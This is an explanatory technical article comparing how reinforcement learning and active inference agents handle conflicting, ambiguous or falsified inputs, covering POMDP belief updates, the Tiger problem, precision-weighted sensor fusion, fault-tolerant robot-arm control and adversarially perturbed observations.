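# Robustness of reinforcement learning and active inference agents to conflicting and ambiguous inputs

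## What are these agents, and what counts as a conflicting or ambiguous input?

An agent is a program or robot that repeatedly acts in an environment and receives information after each action. Reinforcement learning and active inference are two ways to build one. In reinforcement learning, which comes from computer science, an engineer specifies a numerical reward and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience. An active inference agent has an explicit probabilistic model of its environment, uses it to infer what is probably happening, and chooses actions by an extension of the same calculation.

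Neither kind of agent can rely on getting good evidence. A camera shows only one side of a building, instruments drift and give conflicting readings, and real streets differ from the simulator in which the agent learned. Researchers study robustness by measuring how far an agent's performance falls in such conditions, and whether it falls gradually or suddenly.

### Learning from reward

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, compare the two approaches and borrow their definition of reinforcement learning from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. The map is the agent's policy. A policy has a value in each situation, namely the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it sticks to that policy. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, by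 a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

A discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as ending the interaction with 5% probability at each step, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

Model-based methods learn how the environment responds to actions and derive a policy from that. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from recorded experience. When inputs go wrong, an engineer can, at least in principle, check what sensor reading a model-based agent predicted. A model-free agent may not contain such a prediction, in which case the engineer can examine only its response.

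### States that the agent cannot see

The simplest theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes the true state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drop that assumption. Their example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or seventh floor, but unable to tell which floor it is on.

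The formal version of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a reward for each action in each state. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent then observes o. Since the agent cannot read the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for every state it might be in, and revises the belief by Bayes' rule after each step:

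$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

To update its belief, the agent first predicts the probability of each state from its old belief and the known effects of its action. It then multiplies each probability by how probable the observation would be in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the model is correct, the new belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to keep its past observations.

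Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warned in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) that even the best policy that treats the latest observation as the state can perform arbitrarily badly, because two states can look identical but require different actions. Tracking exact beliefs about the state avoids this problem, but agents can compute those beliefs, and the best policy for acting on them, only in small problems, so practical agents approximate. Some reinforcement learning agents use a learned memory instead of an explicit belief, and active inference agents use an approximate inference method described below.

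### The Tiger problem

The same 1994 paper introduced a game small enough to solve by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize, and can either open a door or listen. If it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and from the other door with probability 0.15. In the 1998 version, the reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door.

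At the start the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Suppose that it listens and hears a growl on the left. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.5}{0.85\times 0.5+0.15\times 0.5}=0.85$$

If the next growl comes from the right, the same rule multiplies 0.85 by 0.15 for one side and 0.15 by 0.85 for the other. The products are equal, so the belief returns to 0.5. If the next growl comes from the left instead, the belief rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. Each growl multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 17/3, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other. If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on one side, opening the other door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average.

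| Lead of one side, in growls | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected payoff of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

If the game ends when the agent opens a door, the agent does best on average by listening until it has heard three more growls from one door than from the other. This takes a little over four growls on average, finds the prize about 99.5% of the time, and scores about 5.2 per game after the penalties for listening. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), each agent played 5,000 games of this one-shot version, and a reward-maximising planner that looked several steps ahead matched this performance, with 99.5% success and a mean score of 5.15.

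Their shortsighted agent, which planned a single step ahead, found the prize in 84.6% of games and lost 7.98 per game. These figures are consistent with an agent that listens once and then opens a door. Suppose it has heard one growl on the left and can listen once more before it must choose. If the next growl agrees, it will open the right-hand door. If the next growl disagrees, its belief is 0.5 and both doors are equally good. Neither result gives it a reason to change doors, so it expects to gain nothing from the second growl and to lose 1 by listening for it. The second growl is useful only to an agent that can plan to keep listening after a disagreement. A policy that acts only on the latest growl can also be right at most 85% of the time.

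In the original game, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues, with later rewards discounted. Listening therefore delays the next prize, and Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy opens a door once the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. An agent can follow this policy by keeping track of that difference, without calculating probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent with some memory could therefore learn to play perfectly without storing anything that looks like a belief.

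### Inference as a way of acting

*Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds of agent using the same partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The reinforcement learner maximises the expected sum of rewards, while the active inference agent maximises the evidence for a model of the world that is biased towards the agent's preferred outcomes.

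That model is the generative model, the agent's own account of how states change and how they produce observations. For a single observation it is the product P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s), a likelihood times a prior. In the Tiger problem the likelihood is the 0.85 and the prior is the 0.5. The agent then looks for a belief Q(s) that makes a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible. Sajid and colleagues write it as complexity minus accuracy:

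$$F=\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\ln P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Complexity therefore measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for what the agent observed. After one growl on the left, an agent that keeps its belief at 0.5 has zero complexity but low accuracy, and its free energy is 1.03 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If the agent instead becomes certain, its accuracy is as high as possible but its complexity is also high, and its free energy is 0.86. Free energy reaches its minimum of 0.69 at a belief of exactly 0.85.

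This is the same answer as Bayes' rule gives, because free energy also equals the divergence between Q and the exact Bayesian belief, plus a term that does not depend on Q. The exact belief therefore has the lowest free energy. For a fixed model, minimizing free energy and applying Bayes' rule give different answers only when the agent has to restrict the form of Q to keep the computation manageable.

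How far a piece of evidence moves the belief depends on its precision, the inverse of its variance. If one thermometer's errors have variance 1 and another's have variance 4, their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the first gets four times the weight in the combined estimate. An active inference agent settles contradictory sensor readings largely through such weights. In the Tiger problem, the growl's accuracy of 0.85 plays the role of precision. Each growl multiplies the odds by nearly 6, but at an accuracy of 0.65 it would multiply them by less than 2. Sajid and colleagues also use "precision" for how strongly the agent favours its best-scoring plan over the rest.

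Variational free energy deals with observations that have already arrived. To choose actions the agent needs a score for observations still to come, and this is the expected free energy G. In the literature on active inference, π and the word "policy" usually stand for a candidate sequence of actions. The agent's policy in the wider sense, a rule from beliefs to actions, is what results when it scores such sequences afresh at every step. With C for the agent's preferences, the score is

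$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln P(o\mid C)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

and lower is better. Pragmatic value is high when the plan leads to outcomes that the agent prefers. Reward enters here, since a designer can turn rewards into preferences by making P(o | C) proportional to the exponential of the reward. Epistemic value is the distance that the agent expects its belief to travel once the observation comes in. For the first growl of the game this is 0.27 nats. With a lead of two it is down to 0.035, because one more growl will probably change little. The drive to gather information fades as the belief firms up, with no schedule from the designer. Where the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, a further term can reward observations that would pin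 them down; *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) calls it novelty.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) identifies epistemic value as an especially salient difference between active inference and the classic POMDP, in which information is worth only the extra reward it leads to. However, Cooper and Velasquez prove that in games where the agent observes for a while and then commits, minimising expected free energy is the same as ordinary reward planning with a bonus for information gain, weighted at 1 when information is measured in nats. In the Tiger problem, this bonus made almost no difference. Their expected free energy agent scored 5.23 and the reward planner 5.15, a gap within statistical error, and both found the prize 99.5% of the time. When they removed the pragmatic term and left only the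 information bonus, the agent chose the right door in 50.1% of games. Sajid and colleagues accept that one can read a reward function as a log preference, or the other way round.

With a correct model and enough planning, this game does not distinguish the two families. Any difference in robustness must appear when the evidence or the model is worse than the agent was designed to handle.

### Conflict, ambiguity and model error

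Three troubles can leave the agent in front of the wrong door, and from outside they are easy to confuse.

A conflicting input is two or more pieces of evidence that cannot all be right under the agent's model. The clearest case is a growl on the left followed by one on the right, since the tiger is behind only one door. Conflict can arise even when nothing is broken. If the agent hears the correct side with probability 0.85, the first two growls disagree in about a quarter of games, and the correct response is to return to a belief of 0.5 for each door and keep listening.

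An ambiguous input fits several states about equally well. In the original Tiger problem, for example, after the agent opens a door it hears a growl on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each, whatever the state. These growls don't change the agent's belief, however many it hears. The office robot has the same problem with places that look alike, which is called perceptual aliasing. A belief of 0.5 can thus result from conflict or from ambiguity. If two growls contradicted each other, another growl will help, but if the growls are ambiguous, the agent needs a different source of information or has to act without one.

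Model error is a gap between the generative model and the real environment, for instance when the agent treats each growl as 85% reliable and the true figure is 65%. The agent's confidence can then be wrong even if every step of its reasoning is valid. The evidence can reveal such an error, but only if the agent checks for it. If hearing really were 85% accurate, twenty growls would split ten and ten only about once in 4,800 games, so such a split strongly suggests that the model is wrong. But it leaves the belief about the tiger at 0.5, where it was before the first growl, so an agent whose belief covers only the tiger's position cannot represent this evidence against its model.

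Many model-free agents have no generative model for the evidence to contradict. For them, conflict depends on how the experimenter describes the task. Two cues that agreed throughout training now point to different actions, and the experimenter tests which one the policy follows. Inputs can also be instructions. Two instructions conflict if nobody could carry out both together, and a single instruction is ambiguous if it has two sensible readings.

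The word "ambiguity" needs some care, because neighbouring fields use it for different things. In active inference it names a term in a second way of writing expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o\mid C)]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the observation that remains when the state is known. For a growl with probability 0.85 given the state, H is 0.42 nats. For a growl that is no better than a coin toss, H is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. An agent that minimises G therefore tends to avoid uninformative observations. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a person who lost their keys at night and searches first under the streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there.

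A low ambiguity term does not guarantee that an input is unambiguous. Sajid and colleagues describe low entropy as a sign that outcomes are uniquely informative about hidden states, but this holds only if the states do not share outcomes. If two corridors always look identical, the corridor fully determines the view, so the ambiguity term is zero, but the agent cannot use the view to tell which corridor it is in. Epistemic value does reflect this, because the expected change in belief is also zero.

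In robust control and the reinforcement learning research that draws on it, an "ambiguity set" is the range of possible environments that a designer wants protection against. The term does not refer to ambiguous observations, so "uncertainty set" is the clearer name.

### Robust to what?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, state the aim of robust reinforcement learning as a contest between the policy and the worst member of an uncertainty set 𝓕:

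$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U\in\mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi,U)$$

J is the expected return, and U is whatever may vary: the observed state, the action the machine actually carries out, the rewards, or how states follow one another. The formula has no meaning until someone specifies 𝓕. The words "robust" and "brittle" likewise need a stated perturbation, meaning a controlled change to some part of the problem. An agent is robust to that perturbation if its performance falls gradually and within stated limits as the change grows, and brittle if a small or plausible change makes its performance collapse.

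A high average score in normal conditions (nominal performance) establishes neither. Suppose the tiger sits behind the right-hand door in 98% of games. One agent has learned to open the left-hand door at once, and it earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 per game. Another waits for a lead of three growls and earns its usual 5.2. The first agent has the higher average, but it loses 1 per game if the tiger is on the right in only 90% of games, and 45 if the tiger is on either side equally often. The second agent still earns 5.2, because its rule ignores where the tiger usually sits and only counts growls.

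The listener's rule still depends on how accurately it hears, so the listener is not robust in general. The right threshold is sensitive to that accuracy. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65 in their version of the game, the best policy had to wait for a lead of five instead of two. The first agent's score alone is not evidence of brittleness, because that agent does better than the listener if the keeper never changes his habits.

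A policy that protects against a wider set of environments also has to be more cautious. If 𝓕 includes every position of the tiger and hearing no better than a coin toss, no policy that ever opens a door can guarantee a gain, so the cautious solution is not to play. Xu and colleagues describe a milder, distributionally robust variant that uses what the designer knows about how likely the various environments are. It tends to give less conservative policies and lets the designer choose how much nominal performance to trade for a better worst case.

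## How does an active inference agent settle contradictory sensor readings?

An active inference agent protects itself against a bad sensor through the precision that its generative model assigns to that sensor. It doesn't usually plan for a worst case.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose that two sensors measure the position of a cart on a rail, in centimetres, and that the agent has no other information. Its model treats each sensor's errors as Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, show that free energy then reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. A prediction error is the gap between a reading and the reading that the agent expected from its belief. For readings y₁ and y₂, precisions π₁ and π₂, and a belief centred on μ,

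$$F(\mu)=\tfrac12\pi_1(y_1-\mu)^2+\tfrac12\pi_2(y_2-\mu)^2+\text{constant}$$

The slope of F is zero at the precision-weighted average of the readings, and the curvature there gives the precision of the belief:

$$\mu=\frac{\pi_1y_1+\pi_2y_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{\pi_1+\pi_2}$$

Suppose the sensors read 0 and 10, each with variance 1. The belief is then centred on 5 with variance 0.5. The agent is more certain than either sensor alone would justify, but about a position that neither sensor reported. The readings don't appear in the formula for the variance, so the agent would be just as confident if both sensors had read 5.

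This estimate is correct if the model is correct. But if both variances were 1, readings at least 10 cm apart would occur about once in 650 billion pairs, so the model is almost certainly wrong. The minimum free energy is 25 nats higher than it would be if the readings agreed. No choice of μ can reduce it below this minimum, so an agent that can adjust only μ will keep 5 as its estimate.

If the agent has instead learned that the second sensor's variance is 100, that sensor's precision is 0.01, and the estimate falls to 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1, with a variance of 0.99. An agent that has learned the wrong variance does the same calculation but weights the readings incorrectly.

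### Ways to avoid a compromise

The agent compromises between contradictory readings under the Gaussian model because large errors are practically impossible in that model. A heavy-tailed model gives them a small but realistic probability, so the agent can attribute an extreme reading to sensor error. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi reviewed such models as a way to resolve conflicts between sources of information. As two sources move apart, the one with the heavier tails can lose all influence.

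Suppose the cart's first sensor keeps its Gaussian errors, but the agent models the second sensor's errors with a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. A reading of 10 from the second sensor then moves the most probable position only to 0.2. A reading of 100 moves it to 0.02, whereas the Gaussian model would have moved it to 50.

If both sensors have Cauchy errors, the belief splits into two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9, and a position of 5 is nearly seven times less probable than either peak. This seems to reflect the evidence much more accurately, but it leaves the cart's position unresolved. A third sensor of the same kind reading 0 would make the peak near 0 about a hundred times higher than the other. Most active inference robots can't represent this kind of doubt. Lanillos and colleagues explain that the usual approach restricts the belief itself to a Gaussian,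 which has a single peak, partly because this makes estimation and control a simple quadratic problem.

Both sensors may also be right but about different things, for example if there are two carts. Körding and colleagues (2007) studied this problem in human perception by asking people where they saw a flash and where they heard a sound. A model that first inferred whether the two had a common cause matched people's answers well. The sound's apparent position shifted strongly toward the flash when the two were close together, and less when they were far apart.

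The same calculation works for the rail. Suppose it is 100 cm long, a cart is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the agent initially considers one cart and two carts equally likely. With both sensor variances at 1, readings 2 cm apart raise the probability of a single cart to 91%. At 4 cm it falls to 34%, and at 10 cm it is below one in a billion. The agent can then weight the combined and separate estimates by these probabilities. For readings of 0 and 4, it would place the first sensor's cart at about 0.7, where simple fusion would give 2. This weighting helps if a camera might be tracking the wrong object. It helps less on a robot arm whose sensors certainly measure the same joint, since a large gap between their readings points to a fault.

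### Contradiction in Dempster–Shafer theory

Some engineers avoid ordinary probabilities because a probability of 0.5 can mean either balanced evidence or no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an agent assign belief to sets of possibilities, so an agent with no evidence can put all its belief on the set of all possibilities. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each belief from one by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities the two sets share. If the sets share none, the rule discards the product. It then rescales the remaining products to sum to 1.

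Lotfi Zadeh objected to that last step. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales the 0.0001 to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

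Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's favoured diagnosis a probability of zero, ruling it out completely. If both are right about that, only the tumour is left, and Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities reaches the same conclusion. If the doctors could be wrong, the calculation should allow for it. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable and move the other tenth of their belief to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 left uncommitted.

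Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager moved the contradictory products to the set of all possibilities, which treats conflict as ignorance. Philippe Smets left them on the empty set, where their total measures the conflict. The defenders' reply seems right for sensors, since no engineer should give a physical instrument a zero chance of error. But someone has to know how reliable the instrument is, which is the same problem the precisions posed.

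*Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi, 2025) combines Dempster–Shafer theory with active inference. A simulated drone searches an area for targets. For each cell of its map, it stores a belief that the cell contains a target, a belief that the cell is empty, and a remainder assigned to neither.

The drone in Schubert and colleagues' work merges new observations by the plain Dempster's rule, with no special handling of conflict. If a cell has a belief of 0.3 in "empty" and the drone then makes a detection of strength 0.7, the conflict between them is the product, 0.21. The rule discards it and returns 0.62 for a target, 0.11 for empty and 0.27 uncommitted. The map does not show that the evidence disagreed. The worst outcome in Zadeh's example, where belief collapses onto an unlikely third state, can't occur here because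 a cell has only two possible states. Schubert and colleagues did not test contradictory sensors. Their simulated sensor never makes a false detection, and they report the drone's behaviour only qualitatively.

### Finding a broken sensor on a robot arm

Robot arms provide a more direct test because an arm can measure its own position in several ways. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, other sensors measure how fast the joints turn, and a camera tracks the hand. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) uses these overlapping measurements to detect and exclude a faulty sensor.

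The agent predicts every sensor reading from its belief about the joint angles. It can compare these angles directly with the encoder readings. For the camera, it predicts the hand position using a map from joint angles learned from recorded poses. The agent already uses the differences between predictions and readings, called prediction errors, to minimise free energy, so they can also serve as fault signals without a separate detector.

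The agent then needs an error threshold, since healthy sensors are noisy too. An earlier version of the scheme, from 2020, used a fixed limit. Baioumy and colleagues instead measure the error relative to its normal spread, which they estimate while the sensors are healthy. The agent raises an alarm when this relative error exceeds n/α, where n is the number of readings and α is a probability that the engineer chooses. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is then at most α, whatever the noise's distribution.

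That guarantee covers only a single check, so a controller that checks 1,000 times a second with α at 1% could raise ten false alarms every second without violating it. The real rate is usually far lower because the inequality has to cover every kind of noise, but this makes the threshold less sensitive to small faults. The threshold also offers little protection against an adversary, who could choose false readings that stay just below it.

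An alarm alone doesn't identify the broken sensor, because the belief combines all the readings. One bad reading shifts the belief and creates prediction errors for the healthy sensors too. Baioumy and colleagues therefore run two more estimates in the background, one from the joint sensors alone and one from the camera alone. If the encoder freezes, for example, its reading soon disagrees with the motion that the velocity sensors measure, while the camera-only estimate is unaffected.

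Finally, the agent sets the faulty sensor's precision to zero. In the formula for the cart, this removes the bad reading from the average. The arm continues with the same controller and its remaining sensors.

In the test, a simulated two-joint arm had to move between two target positions. Eight seconds into the run, either the first joint's encoder froze or the camera slipped out of alignment, adding 4 cm to its readings. The camera's ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 1 cm.

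| Fault | Sensor excluded? | Final error, joint 1 (radians) | Final error, joint 2 (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | No | 0.1674 | 0.1176 |
| Frozen encoder | Yes | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
| Misaligned camera | No | 0.0173 | 0.0070 |
| Misaligned camera | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

Without recovery, the frozen encoder left the first joint nearly 10 degrees from its target. With recovery, the agent excluded the encoder 60 milliseconds after the fault and brought the joint within a fifth of a degree of the target. The tests covered only abrupt faults, one at a time. A slow drift in the camera might be harder to detect, because the camera-only estimate would drift with it.

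### When the goal looks like a fault

The 2020 scheme had another problem, inherited from active inference itself. The standard active inference controller moves an arm by building the goal into the prior, so the agent expects its joints to move towards the target and acts to fulfil that expectation. This prior adds another squared error, with its own precision, to the free energy, so the goal shifts the agent's belief just as a sensor reading would.

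Pezzato (2024), in *Exploring Active Inference and Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, gives the steady-state belief for one joint:

$$\mu=\frac{\sigma_\mu\,y+\sigma_y\,(\mu_g-\mu')}{\sigma_\mu+\sigma_y}$$

Here y is the encoder reading, μ_g the goal, μ′ the believed velocity, and σ_y and σ_μ the variances of the sensor and the prior. In one of his simulations, an obstacle blocked the arm while the encoder read −0.355 radians and the goal was −0.2. With both variances at 1 and a believed velocity of 0.053, the belief settled at −0.304, almost 3 degrees from the encoder reading, even though the encoder was working.

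A fault detector measures only the prediction error, so it can mistake this for a broken encoder. The error also jumps whenever the goal changes suddenly, as it does repeatedly in a pick-and-place robot. The 2020 scheme avoided these false alarms because its threshold was very loose, but a loose threshold also misses small faults.

Baioumy and colleagues propose an "unbiased" controller, which moves the goal out of the prior over states and into a separate distribution over actions. The belief is now a weighted average of the readings and a prediction from the previous moment that assumes each joint keeps its current speed. Changing the goal changes the motor commands but does not directly affect the belief.

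*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) compares the standard and unbiased active inference controllers in simulation and on a real seven-joint arm. Pezzato's thesis reports 100 simulated reaching tasks in which something blocked the arm for one to three seconds. The root-mean-square error in the controller's belief about its joint angles was 0.17 radians for the standard controller and 0.0005 for the unbiased one.

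This repair makes the agent more conventional, because it has to remove the goal from the agent's belief, which is the distinctive part of active inference. Baioumy and colleagues note that the agent updates its belief as a Kalman filter does, the standard engineering method for tracking a moving state. They also choose an action rule that converges to a PID controller, a feedback rule used throughout industry. The agent's tolerance of sensor faults is therefore weak evidence for anything distinctive about active inference.

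### Learning how far to trust each sensor

Cutting off a sensor completely is crude if it has become only a little worse. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, let the agent adjust each precision continuously as it works. If ε is a sensor's prediction error and π its precision, the relevant part of the free energy is

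$$\tfrac12\left(\pi\varepsilon^2-\ln\pi\right)$$

Lowering the precision π shrinks the error term but increases the other term, so the agent can't simply ignore every sensor. The sum of the two terms is smallest at π = 1/ε², where the learned variance equals the squared error.

The cart's second sensor could end up with a variance near 100 through repeated updates. If the first sensor's variance stays at 1 and the estimate starts at 5, the second sensor's error is 5, so its variance becomes 25 and the estimate drops to 0.38. The error is now 9.6, which raises the variance to 92 and lowers the estimate to 0.11. The process settles at a variance of 98 and an estimate of 0.10.

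But the agent reached 0.10 only because it held the first sensor's variance fixed. If it had fixed the second sensor's variance instead, it would have reached 9.9 by the same steps. If it learns both variances from this one pair of readings, it will favor whichever sensor has a slight advantage at the start, and will drive that sensor's variance towards zero unless the variance has a lower limit. Precision learning can't identify the faulty sensor from a disagreement alone. The arm also has velocity sensors and a prediction from the previous moment, which the agent can use to decide between the two readings.

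In a simulated test with a frozen encoder, precision learning reduced the mean squared error of the belief about the affected joint from 0.0036 to 0.000054. Detecting the fault and setting the faulty sensor's precision to zero reduced the error to 0.000006, about nine times lower. Precision learning is simpler to set up because it needs no threshold and no earlier data from healthy sensors. However, it estimates each precision from the current reading alone, which can make the belief noisier, and it does not flag sensor failures.

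*Beta Residuals* (Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues, 2022) addresses both weaknesses by having the agent keep a probability distribution over each precision. This is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b. After each reading, the agent adds ½ to a and half the squared error to b. If both parameters start at 1, an error of 10 cuts the expected precision from 1 to 0.03. If both start at 100, as they might after a long run without faults, the same error cuts it only to 0.67, and it takes 20 such errors to reach 0.1. A long record therefore keeps the agent from overreacting to a single outlier but delays its response to a real fault. Averaging Gaussian errors over a gamma-distributed precision gives Student's t distribution, which links this method to the heavy-tailed models.

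One test of precision learning used a simulated car that had to follow a target speed with two identical sensors, one of them faulty. The faulty sensor could freeze, drift or receive a false signal, and the target speed could stay constant, rise steadily or oscillate, which made nine scenarios with 100 runs each. Each method's score was its number of statistically significant wins minus losses against three alternatives, so the maximum was 27. Precision learning scored 21, a method that ignores a sensor once its error crosses a threshold scored 11, and a method with no fault tolerance scored −22.

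The parameter b can also help detect faulty sensors, since large errors make it grow. In a separate simulation with 1,000 faults, Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from b whether a sensor was faulty. Its area under the curve was 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.873 for a classifier that used the ordinary prediction error. The improvement is modest, and training the classifier requires labelled examples of faults, which precision learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

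### Changing the belief or changing the world

Besides changing its belief or its trust in a sensor, an active inference agent can resolve a discrepancy by acting until the reading matches the prediction. In Lanillos and colleagues' formulation, perception and action minimise the same free energy. Perception adjusts the estimated state, and action changes the readings that the agent will receive. If an agent expects its hand to be at a cup and the encoders place it 20 cm away, it can conclude that the hand is elsewhere, or it can move the hand to the cup. The standard controller produces all its movement by acting to make readings match predictions.

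Acting on a discrepancy is dangerous if the sensor is wrong. In the frozen encoder test without recovery, the arm minimised free energy given the bad encoder and the good camera by moving to a position nearly 10 degrees off target. Free energy also depends on the sensor reading and only indirectly on the world, so an action can lower it by changing the reading alone. For example, a heating system built this way could match its predicted reading by warming the thermostat and leaving the room cold.

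The standard controller can also be dangerous with perfect sensors if something prevents the arm from moving as predicted. It keeps adding to its motor command for as long as the sensor readings differ from the prediction, at a rate proportional to that difference times the sensor's precision. When an obstacle or a person blocks the arm, the command grows until the motors reach their limit, and the arm swings past its target once it is free. In Pezzato's blocked-arm simulations, the standard controller overshot by 44% on average and the unbiased one by 12%. When nothing blocked the arm, the unbiased controller overshot more (8% against 0.1%), and it stopped further from the target in both conditions.

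In the standard controller, a sensor's precision sets both how much the agent trusts that sensor and how hard it pushes, so learning the precision also changes the force of the agent's movements. Pezzato notes that the learned value then no longer reflects sensor noise alone.

The test on the real arm, a Franka Emika Panda, examined this danger. A person pushed, pulled and held the arm while it tried to keep its position. When the person let go, the standard controller overshot strongly, which Pezzato warns could be dangerous or damage delicate goods such as fruit. The unbiased controller behaved well. Its command also contains a term that builds up over time, but an engineer can cap that term separately so that the arm stops pushing harder against whatever is holding it. The tests of frozen encoders and misaligned cameras described above were all run in simulation.

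## How do reinforcement learning policies respond to falsified observations?

The robot arm with a frozen encoder recovered because its controller could check each reading against a prediction. A feedforward policy cannot do this, because it is a neural network that turns the current observation directly into an action, with no memory of earlier observations. A false observation therefore produces the action that would suit the situation it describes. This is harmless only if the policy would have acted the same way on the true observation.

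### An adversary between the world and the agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes falsified observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, an adversary ν shows the agent some other state ν(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. This differs from robust decision processes with uncertain dynamics, in which the agent sees the true state. In the paper's example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position plans a route that would be safe from that position, but drives into a wall because it is actually somewhere else.

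The set B(s) contains the states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. These are usually close neighbours of s, since an adversary without limits could make every observation useless. The adversary knows the policy and picks the error that most reduces the policy's expected return, whereas observation errors in a POMDP have fixed probabilities.

How much can the agent lose? Write V for the policy's normal value and Ṽ for its value against the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that

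$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change when the adversary replaces s with ŝ, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). A policy whose action probabilities barely change can therefore lose only a limited amount of reward.

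The bound is very loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005. It is more useful as a hint about what to penalise in training than as a guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also show that when an adversary falsifies observations, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, as there always is in an ordinary decision process. Their example has three states arranged in a circle, and the agent can stay or move on. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3. Without an adversary, the best policy earns 100 in total from any start, again with a discount factor of 0.99. But an adversary that can show any state as any other can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent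 is in state 2 or 3. An agent following this policy then makes the wrong choice every time and earns nothing.

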